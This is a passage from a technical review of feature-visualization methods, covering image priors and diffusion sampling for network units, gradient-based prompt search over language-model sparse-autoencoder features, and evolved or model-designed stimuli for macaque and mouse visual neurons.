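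*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applied activation maximization to a network that sorts photographs into ten categories. It penalized the image's norm and total variation, and randomly shifted, rotated and resized the image during optimization. For a feature associated with golf balls, the image developed from noise into round shapes and then into balls with dimples. These priors mostly date from 2015 and 2017, although the features are newer.

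Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to maximization itself. If a penalty acts as a probability distribution over images, the search finds the single most probable image given the unit, which can be very different from a typical one. Suppose each of the 154,587 pixel values in a CaffeNet input image follows a standard normal distribution. The most probable image is uniform grey, a vector of length 0, but nearly every image drawn at random has a length close to 393.

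Zhou and colleagues instead draw samples from

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(βs(x))

where p is the distribution of natural images, s is the feature's activation and β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Suppose 90% of photographs have an activation of 0, 9% have 2 and 1% have 4. With β = 1, the most active group grows from 1% to about 26% of the samples, and with β = 2 it makes up about 84%. Zhou and colleagues prove that, among all distributions with the same average activation, this one stays closest to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

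Nobody can write down p exactly, so EnergyDPS approximates it with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it in many small steps. At each step, EnergyDPS estimates the finished image, computes the gradient of the feature's activation from that estimate, and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

Zhou and colleagues compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, setting each method to reach about the same activation as the top dataset examples. The average activation was 16.20 for EnergyDPS and 16.51 for MACO. EnergyDPS scored higher on two automatic measures of image quality (0.58 against 0.42 and 6.78 against 4.49), and human raters also found its images clearer. But images that look like good photographs score higher on these measures, and a diffusion model tends to produce such images for any feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge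 that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. EnergyDPS is also slower and needs more memory than ordinary optimization.

### Searching for prompts

Language models take text as input, so the search is for a prompt instead of an image. A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The search can't change a token by a tiny amount, so it has to replace one token with another.

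The model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient predicts how a small change in those numbers would affect the activation. For a large change, the prediction can be badly wrong. Suppose each token is a single number e, and the activation is e(3 − e). At e = 0 the slope is 3, so the gradient predicts an activation of 3 for a token at 1 and 12 for a token at 4, but the true values are 2 and −4.

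GCG uses such predictions to list promising replacements, then runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the best. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested how reliable the predictions were for sparse-autoencoder features. Among the replacements that GCG sampled, those predicted to do better were hardly more likely to improve the prompt, although they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain. Separate runs from the same starting prompt also ended at quite different activations, which suggests that the search often stops at local maxima.

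ADAPT therefore relies less on the gradient. It builds several groups of starting prompts by adding tokens that are likely under the language model. It then replaces tokens, using the gradient half the time and the model's predictions the other half. The groups do not compete, so a prompt that does well early cannot displace prompts in other groups.

Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. ADAPT found a prompt with a higher activation than GCG's for 70.4% of the features. It beat EPO, an evolutionary method that also rewards fluent text, on 78.6%, and BEAST, which uses no gradients, on 84.0%.

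Rewarding fluent text is the counterpart of an image prior, but it helped much less. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, strong penalties lowered activations, and a moderate one did not make prompts easier for raters to interpret. Most of GCG's prompts were gibberish, but those with higher activations were generally easier to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645. Nguyen and colleagues found no such relationship with the image generator. This may be because the vocabulary already acts as a prior. A search over tokens can't combine thousands of changes too small to see, and one recognizable word in a meaningless prompt may be enough to identify a feature.

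### Content from the unit and content from the prior

Supporters of image priors argue that people can learn little from noisy images about how a unit normally behaves, because such patterns almost never occur in photographs. They say a prior removes artefacts and leaves the feature the unit learned to detect. Critics reply that a prior can fill the picture with content that has no effect on the unit.

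Zhou and colleagues gave EnergyDPS a second goal of matching a fixed text description. As they strengthened this goal, the match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the pictures changed completely, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The activation alone left much of the picture open, and the text description determined the rest. A prior that favours natural images could have the same effect but be harder to notice.

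A unit's preferred stimulus depends on which images the search allows. If every image is allowed, the noise from an unregularized search activates the unit more strongly than a regularized picture does. The regularized picture shows only what the unit prefers among the images the regularizer favors. It is still an open question which parts of that picture depend on the unit.

One way to test whether an image reflects the unit or only the prior is to keep the prior and change the unit. Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks, each on 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs and 1,000 of altered ones. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged them for the first network, swapped their colour channels for the second, and blurred them for the third. The same generator, trained only on normal photographs, produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out details, respectively,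 for the units trained on altered photographs. For units trained on ordinary photographs, it often produced coherent, sharp and naturally coloured objects.

This is good evidence that the generator does not impose normal colours or a normal layout on every unit, but weaker evidence about smaller details. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a picture made for the "lawn mower" unit includes grass, the unit has probably learned to respond to grass. But the generator also learned from photographs, in which lawn mowers often stand on grass, so it might have added the grass.

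The opposite test is to keep the unit and change the prior, as Yosinski and colleagues did for the gorilla. Content that appears under every prior is more likely to come from the unit than content that appears under only one. Agreement is weaker evidence if the priors share a bias, and most of them favour smooth or natural images. Disagreement can also mislead. In the two-pixel example, the edge appears with MACO and disappears with total variation, although it accounts for half of the unit's activation on the smooth patch. The best comparison uses priors with different weaknesses. Wang and Ponce used similar logic when they ran searches with two generators on the same site in a monkey's brain.

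A researcher can also edit the picture, for instance by removing the grass from behind the lawn mower, and measure the response again. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch". The generator could draw birds, but the resulting images showed only branches and trees. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird.

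## Images evolved from the firing of macaque neurons

Activation maximization needs a gradient, and nobody can compute one for a living neuron. The genetic algorithms that Connor's group used in V4 and IT don't need one, but the experimenters had to decide beforehand which properties of a shape could vary. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) combined the two approaches in a method called XDREAM, which uses a genetic algorithm to search and an image generator to produce the images.

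The generator was DeePSim, which Nguyen and colleagues had used on CaffeNet. The search adjusts the 4,096 numbers in the generator's input code instead of the 196,608 values in a 256-by-256-pixel colour image. A random change to the code also tends to alter a shape, colour or texture, whereas changing pixels at random mostly adds noise.

### One generation of XDREAM

The monkeys earned drops of water or juice by keeping their eyes on a spot. Meanwhile, images appeared for 100 milliseconds each, with blanks of 100 to 200 milliseconds between them. The search began with 40 codes for blurry grey textures, and each generation then went through the same steps:

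1. The generator turns the 40 codes into images. The monkey sees each image once, mixed in with 40 presentations of reference images, such as faces, body parts, places and line drawings, which do not evolve.
2. The computer measures the firing rate from 70 to 200 milliseconds after each image appears, and subtracts the rate during the first 60 milliseconds, when the image has had little time to affect the cell.
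3. The ten codes with the strongest responses pass unchanged into the next generation.
4. The computer makes 30 new codes, each from two parents. One parent supplies three quarters of the numbers and the other supplies the rest. Each number then has a one-in-four chance of a random change, or mutation.

A strong response makes a code only moderately more likely to become a parent. A code whose response is two standard deviations above the generation's average is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average one, so weaker codes still contribute.

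At this pace, a generation takes 16 to 24 seconds. Ponce and colleagues ran at most 250 generations, which would take 67 to 100 minutes without breaks. The actual sessions lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep looking at the spot.

Each image appears only once per generation, so some codes will reach the top ten by luck. But the monkey sees those ten images again in the next generation, and a code is unlikely to stay in the top ten for long by luck.

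### Results from inferotemporal cortex

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments on IT sites in six monkeys. Some sites were single neurons, and others were multi-unit sites, where the electrode picks up several neighbouring neurons. The response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of the experiments, and the average increase ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across animals. Responses to the reference images stayed about the same or fell slightly, so the cells had not simply become more excitable.

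It is easy to find an image that drives an IT neuron more strongly than a grey texture does, so comparing the best evolved image with the best reference image is a stricter test. Responses to the two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the evolved image drew the stronger response in 24 of those 25. In the other 21 experiments, the difference was not significant. XDREAM thus matched or beat a hand-picked set of images nearly every time, without anyone guessing what the cell responded to, but it produced a clear superstimulus in only about half of the experiments.

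A single neuron in posterior IT, Ri-10, gave one of the clearest results. Over the experiment, its response to the synthetic images rose by about 51 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images fell by about 15, probably because of adaptation. The final images showed a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, rounded pink or brown region with dark spots. Searches on other days produced similar but not identical objects. The object always lay towards the left of the image, as expected for a neuron in the right hemisphere, which mainly receives signals from the left half of the visual field.

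Two days after the first search, Ponce and colleagues showed the same neuron 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each generation, repeating each one 10 to 12 times. Images from later generations still made it fire more than those from earlier ones, so the increase was not due to noise in single spike counts. Five of the ten best natural images showed the head and torso of a monkey, and without them the brown object would have been hard to identify.

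Site Ge-7 was one of the few that responded more strongly to a photograph than to the evolved images. It responded most to pictures of a person who looked after the animals every day in a protective mask and gown. Its response to these pictures was higher by an average of only four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate. The evolved images bore some resemblance to the masked person, and Ponce and colleagues suggest that they isolate the features of the photographs that the site responded to. They also take such images as a sign that experience shapes what IT neurons respond to.

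In *AI Evolved Creepy Images to Please a Monkey Brain* (Yong, 2019), the neuroscientist Margaret Livingstone recalls how the team recognized a masked caretaker in one neuron's evolved image. Such recognition is weak evidence by itself, because people readily see faces in blurry shapes, especially familiar ones. For Ge-7, the ranking of photographs is better evidence because it does not depend on what anyone sees in the evolved image.

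The method also works with groups of neurons. In three monkeys, Ponce and colleagues used the average response of an electrode array, with up to 32 sites, to guide the search. Firing rose at 61%, 93% and 99.5% of the individual sites.

### Tests of the evolved images

Ponce and colleagues first tried XDREAM on CaffeNet, where they could check its results. The best image for a first-layer unit follows from the signs of its weights, and the evolved images resembled these optima. Images evolved for last-layer units matched the categories those units had learned.

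They tested 100 units in each of four layers and compared the evolved images with more than 1.4 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection. Most evolved images activated their unit more than any photograph did. The image for the "honeycomb" unit, for example, activated it about 1.4 times as much as the best photograph.

A similar check is possible in the brain, because experimenters can measure a V1 cell's preferred orientation with gratings. In six experiments on four V1 sites, the researchers analysed the orientations in the part of each evolved image that fell within the receptive field. Their correlation with the separately measured orientation tuning averaged 0.59, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data.

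If an evolved image captures what a neuron responds to, it should also help predict the neuron's response to new pictures. To test this, Ponce and colleagues ran the evolved image and a large set of photographs through AlexNet, a close relative of CaffeNet, and ranked the photographs by how closely their activity in a late layer matched that of the evolved image. During the same session, they showed the same neurons the ten most similar photographs, ten from the middle of the ranking and the ten least similar.

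The evolved images gave the strongest responses, followed by the photographs most similar to them, then the rest. The typical drop from one group to the next was between 6 and 21 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. Similarity to the evolved images therefore predicted the responses, but only coarsely. For one face-preferring neuron, the closest matches were cats, dogs and monkeys, and the most distant were places, textures and objects with long, straight edges. Similarity to the neuron's best photograph might have sorted the pictures just as well.

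In another experiment, Ponce and colleagues moved, resized and rotated three evolved images and three photographs, and checked whether each set kept the same order when ranked by the neurons' responses. The order held up better for the photographs, so they suggested that neurons tolerate fewer changes to a stimulus near their optimum. But they had chosen the photographs to be similar, moderately similar and dissimilar to the evolved image, whereas all three evolved images came from the final generation. If those three drove the neuron about equally, noise alone could easily have changed their order.

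At two sites, Ponce and colleagues also compared XDREAM with a less direct approach. They used features from AlexNet to fit a model to the sites' responses to photographs, then used the model's gradient to design images. The evolved images made the sites fire significantly more than the designed ones did. The model predicted responses to photographs reasonably well, but it overestimated the firing for its own images and underestimated it for the evolved ones.

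### Simulations of the search

Nobody can repeat a search hundreds of times on one neuron, so *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) studied the method's reliability on units in artificial networks, using each unit's activation but never its gradient. Each search had 10,000 image presentations, a realistic number for an experiment with a monkey.

For one unit trained to recognize goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs produced an activation of 30.67, the best of all 1.4 million in ImageNet produced 40.55, and the evolved image produced 72.42. Xiao and Kreiman ran the same test on 100 units from each of four layers in seven networks. In 26 of the 28 layers, the evolved images significantly outperformed the best ImageNet photographs. One of the networks was trained on pictures of scenes, while the generator was trained mainly on pictures of objects, so the method does not require both to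 be trained on the same kind of picture.

To imitate a neuron, Xiao and Kreiman then replaced each activation with a random spike count from a Poisson process, scaled so that a good image produced about 20 spikes. The search became less effective, but in four of the five layers tested its images still beat the best of 10,000 random photographs. Even when a good image produced only five spikes, the search found superstimuli for about half of the units in every tested layer except the deepest.

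Noise also changed which search method worked best. One alternative estimated the gradient by comparing small, opposite changes to the code. It beat the genetic algorithm in the upper layers without noise, but did worse in every layer with noise. An earlier account of the simulations, *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2019), reports that showing each image several times and averaging the counts did not help the genetic algorithm. Repeats make each measurement more accurate but leave time for fewer different images.

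Searches from ten random starting sets reached similar activations, typically within 10% of each other. The images shared colours and shapes but differed in detail. Xiao and Kreiman blended pairs of these images by averaging their codes. In the upper layers, the blend activated the unit less than either original did, which could mean that the unit's activation has several separate peaks.

But a single curved ridge would produce the same dip. The model complex cell from earlier, with response a² + b², gives its maximum response of 1 to both (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its response to their midpoint, (0.8, 0.4, 0), is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. A path of equally good stimuli joins the two, but it follows the circle a² + b² = 1 rather than the straight line between them.

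The search does not always reach the best image. When Xiao and Kreiman started it from a unit's 20 best photographs instead of random codes, it ended at higher activations in the upper layers, so the searches from random codes must have missed the best images there. Ponce and colleagues do not know whether they found the best possible stimuli for their neurons, or whether an IT neuron has a single best stimulus. The simulations also leave out adaptation, which can hinder a search in a living animal.

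### The complexity of evolved images

Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, used the same generator to compare areas along the ventral stream. They ran 252 experiments in two monkeys, recording at the border of V1 and V2, in V4 and in IT. Their search algorithm, CMA-ES, samples each generation of codes from a probability distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the codes whose images evoked the strongest firing.

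The searches succeeded less often further along the stream. The final images evoked a stronger response than the first ones in 97% and 91% of experiments at the V1/V2 border (one figure for each monkey), but in 71% and 83% of those in IT. The IT searches were also slower, taking about 17 generations to reach half of the maximum response, compared with about 11 at the V1/V2 border, perhaps because IT neurons depend on more complex combinations of features, which take longer to find.

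To measure complexity, Rose and colleagues broke each image down into simple wave patterns and calculated what fraction of the patterns they needed to rebuild it. A hand on a white background needs few patterns and scores low, while an aerial view of a city scores high.

| Images | Median complexity |
|---|---|
| Gabor patches | 0.001 |
| Gratings and line shapes | 0.010 |
| Shapes with curved outlines | 0.033 |
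| Textures at the start of a search | 0.033 |
| Images evolved from neurons | 0.16 |
| Images evolved from AlexNet units | 0.21 |
| Images from shuffled codes | 0.22 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.49 |

Rose and colleagues conclude that neurons in the ventral stream encode features about as complex as parts of objects, which are simpler than whole scenes but richer than the bars and outlines physiologists traditionally use.

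However, much of the gap in complexity between evolved images and photographs comes from the generator. Images made from shuffled codes, which contained the same numbers as the evolved codes in a random order, were less than half as complex as photographs, even though no neuron had guided them. The neurons' influence shows in the further drop from 0.22 for the shuffled codes to 0.16 for the evolved ones, a reduction of more than a quarter that appeared in both monkeys.

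Sites at the V1/V2 border often produced black and white contours, V4 sites produced more curves, and IT sites produced things like rounded pink shapes with dark, eye-like spots. The complexity of the images did not differ systematically between areas, which is surprising if neurons further along the visual stream respond to more elaborate features.

Rose and colleagues offer two reasons why the scores might be alike. Most sites were multi-unit, so an image could combine the preferences of several neurons. The images were also two to three degrees wide in most experiments, much larger than a typical V1 receptive field near the centre of gaze. The neuron's firing does little to constrain what the generator draws outside the receptive field, but those parts of the image still count towards the score.

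This second reason may not explain everything. AlexNet units with very small receptive fields produced more complex images than the monkeys' neurons did, which suggests that the V1/V2 sites were sensitive to a larger part of the image. Even so, Rose and colleagues treat their figures as upper limits.

### One site and two generators

Wang and Ponce's paired searches, with DeePSim and BigGAN at the same site, help show what a generator contributes. BigGAN's codes have 256 numbers, and its images look much more like photographs than DeePSim's, but it is less flexible. When Wang and Ponce used each generator to reproduce arbitrary photographs, DeePSim came much closer, while BigGAN tended to produce an object whatever the target was.

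The researchers mixed the images from the two searches at random, so changes in the monkey's alertness would affect both. CMA-ES ran separately for each search, with the same settings except for the initial step size, which they chose to suit each generator. After discarding short or unstable recordings, they had 154 paired sessions from two monkeys. They counted a search as successful if the response in two consecutive generations was significantly higher than in the first two.

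| Area | Paired sessions | Successes with DeePSim | Successes with BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| V4 | 38 | 37 | 20 |
| Posterior IT | 106 | 67 | 65 |

This measure is somewhat unfair to BigGAN because its first images drew stronger responses than DeePSim's in all three areas, which left less room for improvement. Comparing the final responses avoids this problem and shows the same pattern. DeePSim's were clearly higher in V1 and V4, and there was no significant difference in posterior IT. In sessions where both searches succeeded, the final responses in V4 averaged 90% of the site's maximum for DeePSim and 78% for BigGAN. In posterior IT, both averaged 82%.

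The paired pictures often looked nothing alike. At one posterior IT site, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface, while BigGAN began with something like an alpaca and ended with a bird-like creature on grass. The site fired about equally to both final images. Wang and Ponce note that the curve of the bird's neck resembles the edge of the brown surface. At another site, BigGAN produced a dark, rounded object with an orange-red centre, and DeePSim produced a jumble of colours with a similar orange-red patch in the same place.

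People can easily find a shared curve in two pictures after the fact, so Wang and Ponce also looked for overlap by computer. They divided the images into a 13-by-13 grid and measured how well AlexNet's features at each position predicted the site's responses, which gave a map of the regions that seemed to matter. Maps from two searches at the same site had a median correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.004 for maps from different sites.

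A second comparison, of the features in the images themselves, gave an average similarity of 0.414 for pairs from the same site and 0.397 for pairs from different sites. Both differences are statistically reliable but small, and the second is about a fifth of the standard deviation.

Wang and Ponce conclude that the sites responded to local features that can appear in many different scenes. Alternatively, a site might respond to several unrelated things, and each generator found one of them. The overlap supports the first explanation on average, but it is too weak to rule out the second at any particular site. Most of the recordings were also multi-unit, so the responses to two pictures could have come partly from different neurons near the same electrode.

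The two generators' images also differed in when they drew spikes. The searches used the average firing from 50 to 200 milliseconds after an image appeared, and by that measure the generators tied in posterior IT. When Wang and Ponce split the response into 10-millisecond steps, DeePSim's images drew more firing up to about 90 milliseconds, and BigGAN's drew more from about 110 milliseconds onwards. In V4, DeePSim's images drew more firing early, and the two were similar later. Pairs of images that differed more in the timing of their responses tended to look less alike, though the correlation was modest (about 0.3 in magnitude).

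### The same comparison in artificial networks

Wang and Ponce ran the same paired searches on units in artificial networks, where DeePSim outperformed the other generator in every layer, with both gradient and evolutionary searches. This included the final layer, whose units respond to object categories and might seem the best match for a generator that produces images of objects. The gap narrowed in deeper layers but, unlike in posterior IT, never closed.

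Wang and Ponce link this to the tendency of networks to rely on texture and see it as evidence that current networks lack some of the ventral stream's flexibility. Most vision networks also differ in giving a single fixed response to an image, with no later stage in which responses to object-like pictures could catch up.

The length of the search may also affect the comparison. In deeper layers, DeePSim needed more generations to overtake BigGAN, and in posterior IT it took longer to level off (about 22 generations against 18). A recording that ended too early could therefore make the two look equal. Wang and Ponce tried to avoid this by continuing until the responses stopped rising, but noisy spike counts make a plateau difficult to distinguish from a slow climb.

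### What the generator contributes

An experimenter who had used only BigGAN at the first posterior IT site might have described its neurons as responding to birds, and one who had used only DeePSim might have described them as responding to brown curved surfaces. Both pictures drove the neurons equally well, so the generator, not the firing, determined whether the picture showed an animal.

BigGAN failed in all ten V1 sessions, but the same sites responded well to DeePSim's images. The failures are therefore better evidence of a limit on the images BigGAN can generate than of a limit on driving V1 neurons with optimized images.

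Some features of the evolved images are errors introduced by the generator. Several of Ponce and colleagues' images contain a patch with a characteristic shape just right of centre. They recognized it as a known fault of such generators because it appeared in the same position in a variety of contexts, including some simulated searches. A subtler bias in the generator, such as one towards certain colours, would be much harder to spot without a second generator for comparison.

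Experimenters need some generator to find a strong stimulus for a selective unit in the time available, so they cannot avoid the problem by searching over raw pixels. When Xiao and Kreiman tried a pixel search on network units, it worked as well as most generators in an early layer but poorly in the later ones.

Wang and Ponce recommend using more than one image generator, but the two they used differ in architecture, training and the meaning of their codes. "Texture" and "object" are convenient labels for the pictures, but the experiment does not establish that this difference explains the neurons' responses. Testing that would require generators that differ in only one of these three respects.

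## Images designed with a network model to control neural activity

XDREAM uses recording time for every image it tries. An experimenter can instead fit a model to a neuron and search for the best image inside the model, where trying an image takes no recording time and the gradient is available. Ponce and colleagues compared the two approaches at two sites, and the evolved images did better. Other groups have made the model-based approach their main method. It has four steps:

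1. Record the neuron's responses to a set of natural images.
2. Fit an encoding model, which predicts the neuron's response to any image.
3. Run activation maximization on the model.
4. Show the resulting image to the same neuron, along with control images.

### Fitting an encoding model

Researchers often build the model on a network that already recognizes objects. They keep the network's weights fixed, run each image through it and take the activations of the units in one layer, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, as features. The predicted response to an image x is

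r̂(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + c

Fitting the model means choosing the weights w and the constant c that bring the predictions closest to the recorded responses. The recordings determine only how the features combine, because the features come from the network's earlier training.

To test the model, researchers hold back some of the images and correlate its predictions with the neuron's responses to them. A correlation of 1 means the predictions and responses rise and fall together perfectly, although the predictions may be too large or too small. For example, predictions of 10, 20 and 30 spikes correlate perfectly with responses of 20, 40 and 60.

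The chain rule gives the gradient of r̂ with respect to the pixels, so the search can treat the model neuron like any other unit. But a search for the highest prediction also favours images whose responses the model overestimates. Only the fourth step can show whether the neuron responds as the model predicts.

### Two kinds of control in macaque V4

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo applied this procedure to V4 in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis* (2019). The recordings came from three macaques, and Ren and Bashivan reused them in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024). The natural images were 640 grey-scale pictures, each showing a computer-rendered object, such as a car, a chair or a face, on an unrelated background. The monkeys saw each picture at least 31 times, and the response was the average firing rate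 from 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared. The encoding models used features from AlexNet.

Bashivan and colleagues designed images for two goals. The first, called "stretch", was to drive one recording site as hard as possible. According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*, the designed images drew more firing than any picture of a real-world object at 40 of 59 sites. They generally raised firing 39% above the site's maximum for real-world images. They also did better than patterns previously designed for neurons in the ventral stream.

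The pictures of objects were a fairly weak standard because there were only hundreds of them. Xiao and Kreiman compared their evolved images with the best of 1.4 million photographs, though only in artificial networks.

The second goal, "one-hot" control, was to raise the firing at one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The image that most excites one site may excite its neighbours nearly as much. Suppose two pixel values, a and b, change the firing at one site by 3a + 4b and at another by 4a + 3b, with the image's energy, a² + b², fixed at 1. The image (0.6, 0.8) raises the first site's firing by 5, the maximum, but also raises the second's by 4.8. The image (−0.6, 0.8) raises the first site's firing by only 1.4 and leaves the second's unchanged.

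The designed images came closer to one-hot control than hundreds of naturalistic images did. One-hot control is a harder test of the models than stretching. A pattern that excites V4 neurons in general could succeed at stretching, but one-hot control also requires the models to predict correctly which sites will stay quiet.

Both kinds of image contained complicated curves and textures but no nameable objects. Each recording site could include several neurons, so the complexity might have come from mixing their preferences. Later recordings used probes that separate the spikes of individual V4 neurons. Images optimized for single neurons also contained textures, curves and even eye-like shapes, which makes mixing a less likely explanation.

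### Optimized images for mouse V1

In *Inception Loops Discover What Excites Neurons Most Using Deep Predictive Models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues ran the same kind of experiment on mouse V1. Physiologists firmly expected the best stimulus there to be a Gabor patch (a grating that fades toward its edges), as most models of V1 imply, including the usual complex-cell model.

The mice's neurons made a protein that glows when a cell is active. With a microscope, the researchers could follow more than 2,000 neurons at once in each of five awake mice and find the same cells again on later days. On the first day, each mouse saw 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each.

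Walker and Sinz trained a network on the recordings instead of using an existing one. All the neurons shared three convolutional layers, and each had its own weights for combining the resulting features. The model also accounted for where the mouse was looking, how wide its pupils were and whether it was running. Its predictions reached 77.8% of the accuracy that the noise in the recordings allowed.

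They then chose 150 neurons per mouse and spent the night computing an image for each neuron. They used Erhan and colleagues' method, but averaged the gradient over four separately trained copies of the model and blurred the image after every step to suppress fine-grained noise. On later days, the mice saw each optimized image 20 times.

Many of these images looked nothing like Gabor patches. They had sharp corners, checkerboards, irregular dots and curved strokes. Walker and Sinz compared them with four kinds of control image:

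- **Linear image:** the best image according to a version of the model without its nonlinear steps.
- **Gabor patch:** the patch with the highest predicted response.
- **Photograph patch:** the best of 5,000 new photographs according to the model, after cropping to the area of the optimized image and adjusting to the same contrast.
- **Full photograph:** the uncropped version of that photograph.

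| Control | Neurons | Optimized image stronger | Significantly stronger | Control significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear image | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Photograph patch | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Full photograph | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The last three comparisons come from a single mouse. Among 150 neurons, chance alone should produce about four significant results in favour of the control, so some of the 11 neurons probably preferred the photograph.

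The model's predictions determined the choice of Gabor patches and photographs as well as the design of the optimized images. If the model underestimated a neuron's response to a photograph, a photograph that would have driven the neuron strongly could be left out of the comparison. A larger collection would also have contained photographs that produced stronger responses. The model predicted that, on average, only two of the 5,000 photographs would produce more than three quarters of the response to the optimized image.

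Walker and Sinz first kept cells that both the full model and the linear one predicted fairly well, then favoured those for which the full model had the largest advantage. These cells are the most likely to depart from the textbook description, so the results don't show how common such preferences are in mouse V1. They also provide little evidence about cats or monkeys.

The requirement for a good linear prediction probably excluded most cells that behave like the complex-cell model, because no linear filter can capture their responses. This may help explain why searches from different random images ended at the same pattern. Walker and Sinz think the agreement suggests that the selected cells had few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the image that leave the response the same. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* later used the same kind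 of loop to look for invariances in mouse V1. It reports that neurons tend to be more invariant than the neurons that send them signals.

Walker and Sinz also used each optimized image as a linear filter, multiplying it pixel by pixel with photographs to predict the neuron's responses. The linear images predicted these responses better, even though they drove the neurons less. An optimized image contains combinations of features that a cell responds to especially strongly, but it may not be a good template for the cell's responses to other pictures.

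### Searches in a digital twin

Once researchers have a digital twin, they can continue the search after the recording ends. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used digital twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4 to screen 200,000 rendered scenes and 1,281,167 photographs. Showing all of these to a monkey once, at ten images a second, would take about 41 hours. The study also synthesized the most and least exciting images for each neuron.

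*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes its reliance on predicted responses as its most important limitation, but gives several reasons to trust those predictions. Earlier experiments in living animals had confirmed predictions about images from digital twins. The analysis included only neurons whose responses to new images the models predicted accurately. For neurons that were not too selective, the predictions were similarly accurate at high and low levels of activity. Different models also agreed about the selected images.

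Agreement between the models makes it less likely that a result comes from an error specific to one network, but models fitted to the same recordings can share errors.

Experimenters have also tested optimized images on single V4 neurons. For 55 neurons in one macaque, they recorded responses to photographs, fitted the models and showed the optimized images, all on the same day. The controls for each neuron were the seven patches from 5,000 photographs that the model predicted would excite it most, matched to the optimized image in size, position and contrast. On average, the optimized images drew stronger responses than the controls.

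### Accuracy on synthesized images

Encoding models are trained on natural images, but the search produces images of a different kind. Ren and Bashivan measured how much accuracy the models lose on such images. They built encoding models on 38 networks, fitted them to V4 responses to naturalistic pictures, and tested them on the images that Bashivan and colleagues synthesized in 2019.

With features from ResNet50, a 50-layer network, the correlation between predicted and measured responses to naturalistic pictures was above 0.6 at 85% of the sites and never below 0.4. For the synthesized images, it was above 0.6 at 38% of the sites and below 0.4 at 40%.

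Noisy recordings cannot account for this drop, because Ren and Bashivan used only sites that responded consistently to repeated images. When they fitted a model to the responses to synthesized images, it predicted responses to other synthesized images more accurately but failed almost completely on the naturalistic pictures. ResNet50's features could describe the neurons' responses to either kind of image, but fitting to one kind alone did not produce weights that worked for both.

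These results are compatible with the success of the stretch experiment. Driving a site beyond its natural maximum takes only one image that works, while a high correlation requires the model to predict how the site responds to many synthesized images, including those designed for other sites.

A network's skill at recognizing objects, even in sketches, paintings and corrupted photographs, was a poor guide to how accurately it predicted neural responses to synthesized images. Training against adversarial examples seemed to help more, since the five networks that best predicted these responses had all been trained this way. This is probably because ordinary networks are sensitive to small patterns that neurons ignore, and gradient ascent exploits that sensitivity.

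Accuracy is not always lost. The models for the 55 single V4 neurons used a network trained in this way, and their average correlation was about 0.61 both for photographs and for a mixture of optimized images and photograph patches. But the experimenters had selected the best-predicted neurons in each session, which favours a good result.

### From control to understanding

In *Machine Learning Optimizes Images for Stimulating Monkey Neurons*, Williams quotes Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist and co-author of the mouse study, as saying that such methods could help researchers "open the black box of the brain". Designing an image that drives a neuron beyond its previous maximum is a more demanding test of a model than predicting the neuron's responses to more photographs. The test can also provide evidence against a model. In mouse V1, images designed with the linear model usually drove neurons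 less strongly than those designed with the full model, which is evidence that the nonlinear steps matter.

But a model can pass this test and still be wrong about what drives the neuron. Suppose φ₁ measures how much fur an image contains, φ₂ measures curved outlines, and a neuron's response is 10φ₁. If the two features are equal in every photograph the animal sees, the model 5φ₁ + 5φ₂ fits the recordings perfectly. In the photograph that elicits the strongest response, both features equal 0.5 and the response is 5.

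If the search can use any image for which φ₁² + φ₂² is at most 1, the model's best image has both features at about 0.71, with a predicted response of 7.1. The neuron does respond at 7.1, which is 41% above its highest response to any photograph. Curved outlines have no effect on this neuron, and an image with φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0 would have produced a response of 10, but the experiment still looks like a complete success. An image with curved outlines and no fur would reveal the model's mistake, because the model predicts a response of 5 and the neuron would not respond.

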